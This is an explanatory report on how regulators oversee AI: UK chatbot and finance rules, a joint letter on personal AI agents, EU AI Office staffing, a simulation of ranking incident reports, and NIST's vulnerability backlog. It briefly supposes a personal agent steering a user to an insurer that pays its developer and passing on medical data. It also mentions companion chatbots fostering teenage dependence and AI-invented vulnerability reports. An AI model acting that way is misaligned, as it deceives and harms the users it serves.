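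In Britain the main obstacle was again the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers a chatbot that is a regulated service or part of one. On an app where users create and share characters, the characters' messages can count as content that users share. The rules on illegal content don't apply if a company's own chatbot sends the same message in a private conversation without searching the internet, though a parent or child would see no difference.

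On 16 February 2026 the government announced an amendment to bring all AI chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. Companion chatbots can also cause harm that is legal, for instance by encouraging a lonely teenager to rely on them. Much of this harm is ongoing, and duties on illegal content would cover little of it.

### British finance and the decision to rely on existing rules

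Britain's financial regulators chose not to write special rules for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, relies mainly on two existing regimes. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for particular areas of a firm. The Bank of England took a similar approach to financial stability.

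In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called this approach "wait-and-see" and warned that it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and who is responsible when it causes harm. It also wanted stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks. The committee also criticized the government, which had had the power since 2025 to put technology companies that banks depend on under direct supervision but had not yet used it.

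The regulators replied that their rules already cover AI because the rules concern results, whatever technology a firm uses. The FCA also argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date, since the technology changes every few months.

This is a good defence for banks and insurers. If a bank's chatbot steers customers into unsuitable loans, the Consumer Duty applies at once, and the FCA doesn't have to decide whether the software counts as AI. The Epic sepsis model shows what can happen when a regulator must first decide what category a product belongs to. The committee also had a point, because a firm can't tell from a rule about "good outcomes" how much testing is enough, or which executive should answer for a model that a supplier updates overnight.

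The defence is much weaker for companies outside the FCA's remit. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the regulator's 2026 review of AI in retail finance. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) linked the review to the MPs' criticism. In *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Mills as saying that more than a quarter of British consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice. Many don't realise that they lack the protections they would have with a regulated adviser. Mills also warned that reliance on a few technology suppliers could create risks across the system.

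The FCA's remit affects which problems it hears about. A customer whose bank gives bad advice through a chatbot can complain to the bank, and then to the financial ombudsman. Firms report their complaint numbers to the FCA, so a cluster of complaints may show up in its data. Someone who gets the same advice from a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have these options. The FCA could then see few complaints about AI and conclude that existing rules were working, even if most of the bad advice came from companies it doesn't supervise.

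PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) described the review as a call for tougher rules. In Stanciuc's more cautious account, Mills said Britain should consider whether to regulate the models. That is still a notable change for a regulator that had defended its existing rules six months earlier.

FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives further advice through examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from the FCA's supervision of firms. It met the committee's deadline, but examples are less useful than a clear rule when a firm and its supplier blame each other. The public evidence does not show that the FCA missed a problem, because the committee warned of future harm and did not identify a warning sign that the FCA had failed to pursue.

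### The letter about personal AI agents

Personal AI agents, which can shop, book and manage accounts for their users, can fall under several regulators at once. Suppose an agent chooses an insurance policy for its user, favours an insurer that pays its developer, and passes on the user's medical history to get a quote. The FCA would be interested in the insurance, the CMA in the hidden payment and the ICO in the medical data. If the agent also searched the web or posted messages for its user, Ofcom might have a role.

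The four regulators, which coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), anticipated these products. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper from March 2026, covered the risks of AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, published on 30 October 2026, explained how existing law applies to personal agents.

On 16 November the regulators wrote jointly to the Chancellor and three other ministers. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their work that also sets out what they expect of firms bringing agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's main complaint, which is that although some firms had approached the regulators early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

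The regulators had done their horizon scanning and agreed on how the law applied, but they depended on developers to tell them what was about to launch. A developer might also brief one regulator and assume that was enough. The complaint comes from only one side and does not establish that anyone has been harmed, but it is good evidence that regulators with broad powers can lack basic information about a product before its release, when changing it would be cheapest.

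Eight days later Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The paper addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, including companies that the FCA may not supervise. Tom Loosemore thinks the government has been slower than the regulators, because no senior minister or official has said how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could cost its user more than a bad purchase would, and none of the four regulators focuses mainly on public services.

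## Ranking reports when staff and expertise are short

Good criteria for choosing cases don't help much if reports arrive faster than staff can read them. Suppose an oversight body receives 40 reports a month that deserve a look, and its staff can examine 20. After a year, 240 reports are waiting. If staff take them in order of arrival, a new report waits a year. If they start with the most urgent, they may read an urgent new report the same day, but they will never reach the least urgent ones, which are in effect dropped even though nobody decided they were unimportant.

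### How many people there are to read them

The EU AI Office has published more about its staffing than most. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined staff of 71 for the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the office was adding 38 people, possibly in the same round of recruitment. The whole office had more than 140 staff, according to the parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández.

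| Body | Staff or budget | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, evaluation unit | 36 | July 2026 |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | Summer 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 |
| CAISSI (United States) | Budget of $10 million | November 2026 |
| NHTSA, investigative divisions and two supporting ones | 88 | 2021 |
| FDA, AI scientists in its main unit for AI devices | About 25, after losing about 15 | Early 2025 |

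These figures are not directly comparable. Most of NHTSA's 88 people, for example, deal with ordinary mechanical faults. The British figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also explains why the British institute and the AI Office have grown at such different speeds. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn over $1 million. It hires only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities, and takes months to fill a post, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute pays more than usual civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts.

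Keeping people may be as hard as hiring them. In a July recruitment notice, the EU AI Office (2026) offers a one-year initial contract that can be extended to six years in total. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people, nearly three times what they have now. Eight think tanks have since asked for the 36-person team to grow to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). An open letter that Uuk summarises also asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results, noting that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. An official can read such a declaration in an afternoon, but checking it may require a specialist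 and access to the model.

### Four ways to order the same reports

In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca simulated an oversight body that had time for only half of its work. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the European Commission's research centre, though the paper does not state the Commission's position. The three researchers expected reports to increase beyond what staff could handle, partly because the OECD's monitor recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023. That increase also reflects growing press interest.

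In the simulation, ordinary users send an average of 25 reports a month, organised public testing exercises send 12, and experts send 5. Each report has a cost in staff time and two other values. Accessibility, $a$, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how easily someone could encounter or exploit the risk. Potential damage, $d$, describes how bad the result would be. Together they give a priority score:

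$$p = \ln(1 + a \times d)$$

A report about a common problem with modest damage, where $a = 0.7$ and $d = 150$, scores $\ln(106)$, or about 4.7. A report about a rarer but much more harmful problem, where $a = 0.3$ and $d = 2{,}000$, scores $\ln(601)$, or about 6.4, so it goes first. The logarithm keeps extreme values from dominating. The product of accessibility and damage is nearly six times as large for the second report, but its score is only 37% higher.

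Cebrian and colleagues compared four rules:

- First come, first served.
- Random choice, as a control.
- Highest priority first.
- Priority with variety, which adjusts each score according to how much the report adds to the range of risks in the batch.

The simulation ran each rule 100 times over 15 months. It used the first three months to measure the normal workload, then gave the body capacity for half of it.

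| Rule | Mean damage per report examined | Mean work per report | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

The last column is not in the paper. It divides the second column by the third, which gives a fairer comparison for an office that is short of time. Reports chosen by priority were about three times as damaging as those taken in order of arrival, but they also took longer to handle, so choosing by priority addressed about 2.4 times as much damage per unit of work. The variety rule addressed 18% less damage per report than pure priority but only about 5% less per unit of work, which is a small loss for covering more kinds of risk. The gap between first come and random is probably due to chance, because neither rule is based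 on damage.

An agency that wanted to copy the priority rule would have to choose between the paper's formula and what the simulation seems to have done, and the two could produce nearly opposite results. The formula picks the batch with the highest total score that fits the available staff time, which would favour reports that take little work. By the paper's figures, an average expert report takes about 26 units of work and an average user's report about 5. The time needed for one expert report scoring 6.4 would cover five users' reports scoring 4.7 each, which total more than 23. Yet the simulated office chose reports that took more work than average, so it apparently started with the highest score and worked down the list.

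### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The priority rule picked more expert reports than the unranked rules did, partly because Cebrian and colleagues assumed that expert reports tend to involve more damage. They drew each report's damage from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They set its scale at 100 for ordinary users, 200 for organised testing and 500 for experts, and gave experts a longer tail of extreme cases.

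The published results fit a version of this distribution that starts at zero. In that version, the average damage is 50 for a user's report, 200 for one from organised testing and 1,000 for an expert's. Reports picked at random from that mix would average 206, almost exactly the 205 in the results. An average expert report therefore counted as 20 times as damaging as an average user's report before any rule ranked them. A table in the paper's supplement gives the expert scale as 250, which would halve that ratio.

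The simulation also fixes in advance which topics each group reports. Experts never report privacy problems, misinformation or bias, and ordinary users never report security flaws. Any rule that favours experts will therefore push privacy and misinformation down the list.

An office that ranked reports lower because of who sent them would risk losing some of its best evidence. A state trooper wrote the key report on GM's ignition switch, and school bus cameras recorded many of Waymo's violations. Experts may find worse problems on average, but that average is a poor guide to a single report.

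The simulated office also knows every report's accessibility and damage exactly, an assumption that matters even more for a real agency. Real officials have to estimate both from a few paragraphs. If their estimates were unrelated to the true values, ranking by priority would be the same as choosing at random, and mean damage would fall from 559 to about 205. Ranking helps less when the people scoring the reports are less skilled, so an agency short of expertise gets through fewer files and also gains less from ranking them.

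### The test on ChatGPT conversations

Cebrian and colleagues also tested the method on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations labeled as toxic in a public dataset, comparing the priority rule with first come, first served. The priority rule handled the high-damage conversations early, while first come, first served left many of them waiting.

This shows that the method can handle a large set of records, but it is weak evidence that it finds serious risks. The damage values came from an automated toxicity detector, which looks for content such as insults, threats and obscenity. The test used the same values to rank the conversations and to judge the ranking, so the priority rule was almost certain to do well. Accessibility was the number of exchanges in the conversation, capped at ten. A short, polite conversation in which someone planned a cyberattack could score low on both damage and accessibility.

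The test also used conversations that nobody had reported. They had no expert or public source, so the test could not show whether the rule neglects ordinary users. A second test, on 10,165 records from another chatbot, had similar limits. The records that staff would have handled had a mean priority of 0.63 with ranking and 0.57 without it.

### When ignored people stop reporting

The most worrying result concerns what happens over time. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that people report more when an oversight body examines their reports and less when it ignores them. Each source has an incentive level $I$, which changes every month:

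$$I_{\text{next}} = I \times \big(1 + \gamma(\pi - \beta)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the source's reports that the body examines, $\beta$ is the share that people expect it to examine, and $\gamma$ sets how fast they react. The model keeps $I$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

Suppose users expect the body to examine half of their reports, it examines a fifth, and $\gamma$ is 0.2. Their incentive to report falls by 6% a month and reaches the minimum in the twelfth month. If their reports fall in proportion, they drop from 25 a month to about 12, while the experts see the body acting on their own reports and send more.

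A second part of the model makes each kind of risk rarer when the body deals with it and more common when it doesn't. In the simulation, security and alignment problems declined, while problems with content moderation and user experience returned. An office in this position would see fewer complaints about content moderation as the problem got worse, and could easily mistake this for success.

This result comes from the simulation's equations rather than from observing real complainants, who might also react to neglect by complaining more loudly or going to the press. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to justify keeping a tenth of an office's time for reports picked at random from the bottom of the list. Based on the simulation's figures, this would reduce the damage addressed by at most about 10%, even if the random picks turned up nothing. It would also give the office some idea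 of what its ranking misses. Telling people what happened to their reports would probably help too.

### A real ranking rule under overload

The US National Vulnerability Database is a real example of the task in the simulation. It is a public catalogue of software security flaws, run by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Software makers and researchers submit flaws to a shared list, and NIST's contractors add details such as a severity score and the affected products. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first. The database handles many technical reports of very uneven importance, though it is not an AI oversight body.

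NIST's contract for this work lapsed in February 2024, and processing almost stopped. The agency promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month to meet that deadline, but it had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025.

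NIST was already supposed to put the most dangerous flaws first, including those in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. But NIST had set no time limit for them. The auditors considered one weekday reasonable and found that NIST had taken longer for 34% of the 226 flaws they checked. Federal agencies have only two weeks to fix such flaws, so a delay in getting the details leaves them less time.

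On 15 April 2026, after receiving a draft of the audit, NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists what now gets priority:

1. Flaws in CISA's catalogue, within one business day of being added.
2. Flaws in software that the federal government uses.
3. Flaws in critical software, as an executive order defines it. This includes software that runs with special privileges or controls access to data.

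NIST still lists other flaws in the database, but it labels them "lowest priority" and sets no date for analyzing them. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff had fallen behind despite processing nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. It also moved its backlog of flaws published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

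The rule is easier to apply than the simulation's score because its criteria are mostly facts that someone can look up. Checking whether attackers are using a flaw, or whether a federal agency runs the program, takes less judgement than estimating potential damage.

The audit shows how unreliable such estimates can be. Three of the inspector general's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of flaws using the standard severity system, and two of them scored each flaw. They gave identical ratings to only 8 of 69, or 12%. This is a strict test, because each rating combines eight judgements. Two people who agreed on each judgement 77% of the time would match on all eight only about 12% of the time. NIST objected that its analysts have months of training and that a colleague checks every score. But if trained specialists using a detailed public standard disagree this often, a new score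 for AI incidents is unlikely to be more consistent at first.

The rule will also miss some important flaws, and NIST openly accepts this. A flaw in a program that only schools use might stay low priority until attackers exploit it. Users can email NIST to ask for an analysis, which is a useful safeguard, but someone must first recognise that the flaw matters. NIST then schedules the work "as resources allow". Moving the backlog to "Not Scheduled" was more honest than promising again to clear it, but it did not reduce the risk from those flaws.

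Some of the shortage was avoidable. CISA had started its own programme in May 2024 to add the same kinds of detail, and the auditors found at least 21,000 cases where both agencies had done the same step for the same flaw. NIST would not use CISA's work until March 2025, because its system could not show who had done it. European officials could run into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a proposal by Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, for the Commission's Digital Services Act team and the AI Office to develop a shared risk matrix. Without one, both teams might examine the same report, or each might leave it to the other.

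### Whether missing expertise has changed decisions

The evidence that regulators have too few experts is much stronger than the evidence that this makes their decisions worse. For the AI Office, it mostly shows a shortage. Uuk cites a New York Times report, based on more than 20 interviews, that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. Uuk's summary does not name a decision that would have gone differently with more experts. According to the report, fears about competitiveness and the law's exemption for testing were also to blame, and hiring would not remove either.

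Many of the AI Office's safety staff come from cybersecurity, according to Henna Virkkunen's parliamentary reply. Their background is reassuring for reports of hacking by AI agents, but it does not show whether they can recognise a serious report, or how well they would judge reports about biological weapons or psychological harm.

The vulnerability database provides better evidence because the auditors estimated what a fully trained team could have done. NIST had no such team until November 2024, and it also gave analysts other tasks. The auditors calculated that even if every analyst had been trained and had worked only on flaws, NIST could have processed about 5,300 a month, short of the 6,200 it needed. Missing skills made the backlog worse, but training alone would not have let NIST meet its target.

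The clearest example of missing expertise affecting a decision is GM's ignition switch, where NHTSA staff decided against an investigation while unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy. The early closure of the Autopilot case is a weaker example, because the investigators' choice of question mattered more than their training. In both cases, which involved cars, auditors and later investigations reconstructed what the staff had known. AI bodies could be making similar mistakes that nobody has yet had the chance to reconstruct.

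### Sorting reports with AI

Even an unreliable AI system could greatly help an overloaded office choose which reports to read. Suppose 1,000 reports come in, 20 of them warrant action, and staff can read only 100. If they picked 100 at random, they would find two of the 20 on average. With a mediocre AI system that ranked half of those 20 in its top 100, they would find ten.

Letting the same system close the other 900 would be risky. If a model consistently misses a certain kind of harm, it will rank every report of that harm too low, whereas a group of human readers might disagree with one another and catch some of them. Staff would need to keep reading a random sample of the reports the system ranked low.

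There is little direct evidence on how well AI does this job. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General repeated its severity test with an AI model and found about as much inconsistency as among its specialists. So a model might score severity more cheaply but not more consistently. METR's trouble using AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts is another reason for caution.

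The US government is nevertheless interested in using AI. In August 2026, NIST asked for public input on how to bring AI and automation into the vulnerability database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The request had 30 questions and closed on 13 October. The government has also announced Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for software flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said its promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

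AI also makes overload worse, because it can write convincing reports of problems that don't exist. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* (2026) describes a batch of reported flaws that reached the government's database although AI had invented nearly all of them. One had the maximum severity score of 10. The security company JFrog found that six supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, were fictional.

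A ranking by claimed severity would have put the worst of these invented flaws at the top. Two of NIST's three criteria might not have excluded them either, since both are based on the importance of the software, and SQLite is almost certainly used somewhere in the federal government. Invented flaws are much less likely to meet the third criterion, known attacks, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, but a real flaw meets it only after someone has been attacked. An AI oversight body could get some of the same protection earlier by asking for evidence that its staff can check, such as the full conversation or the steps to reproduce the behaviour. It would have to allow for people who can't provide this, since a parent worried about a child's chatbot may have only a few screenshots.
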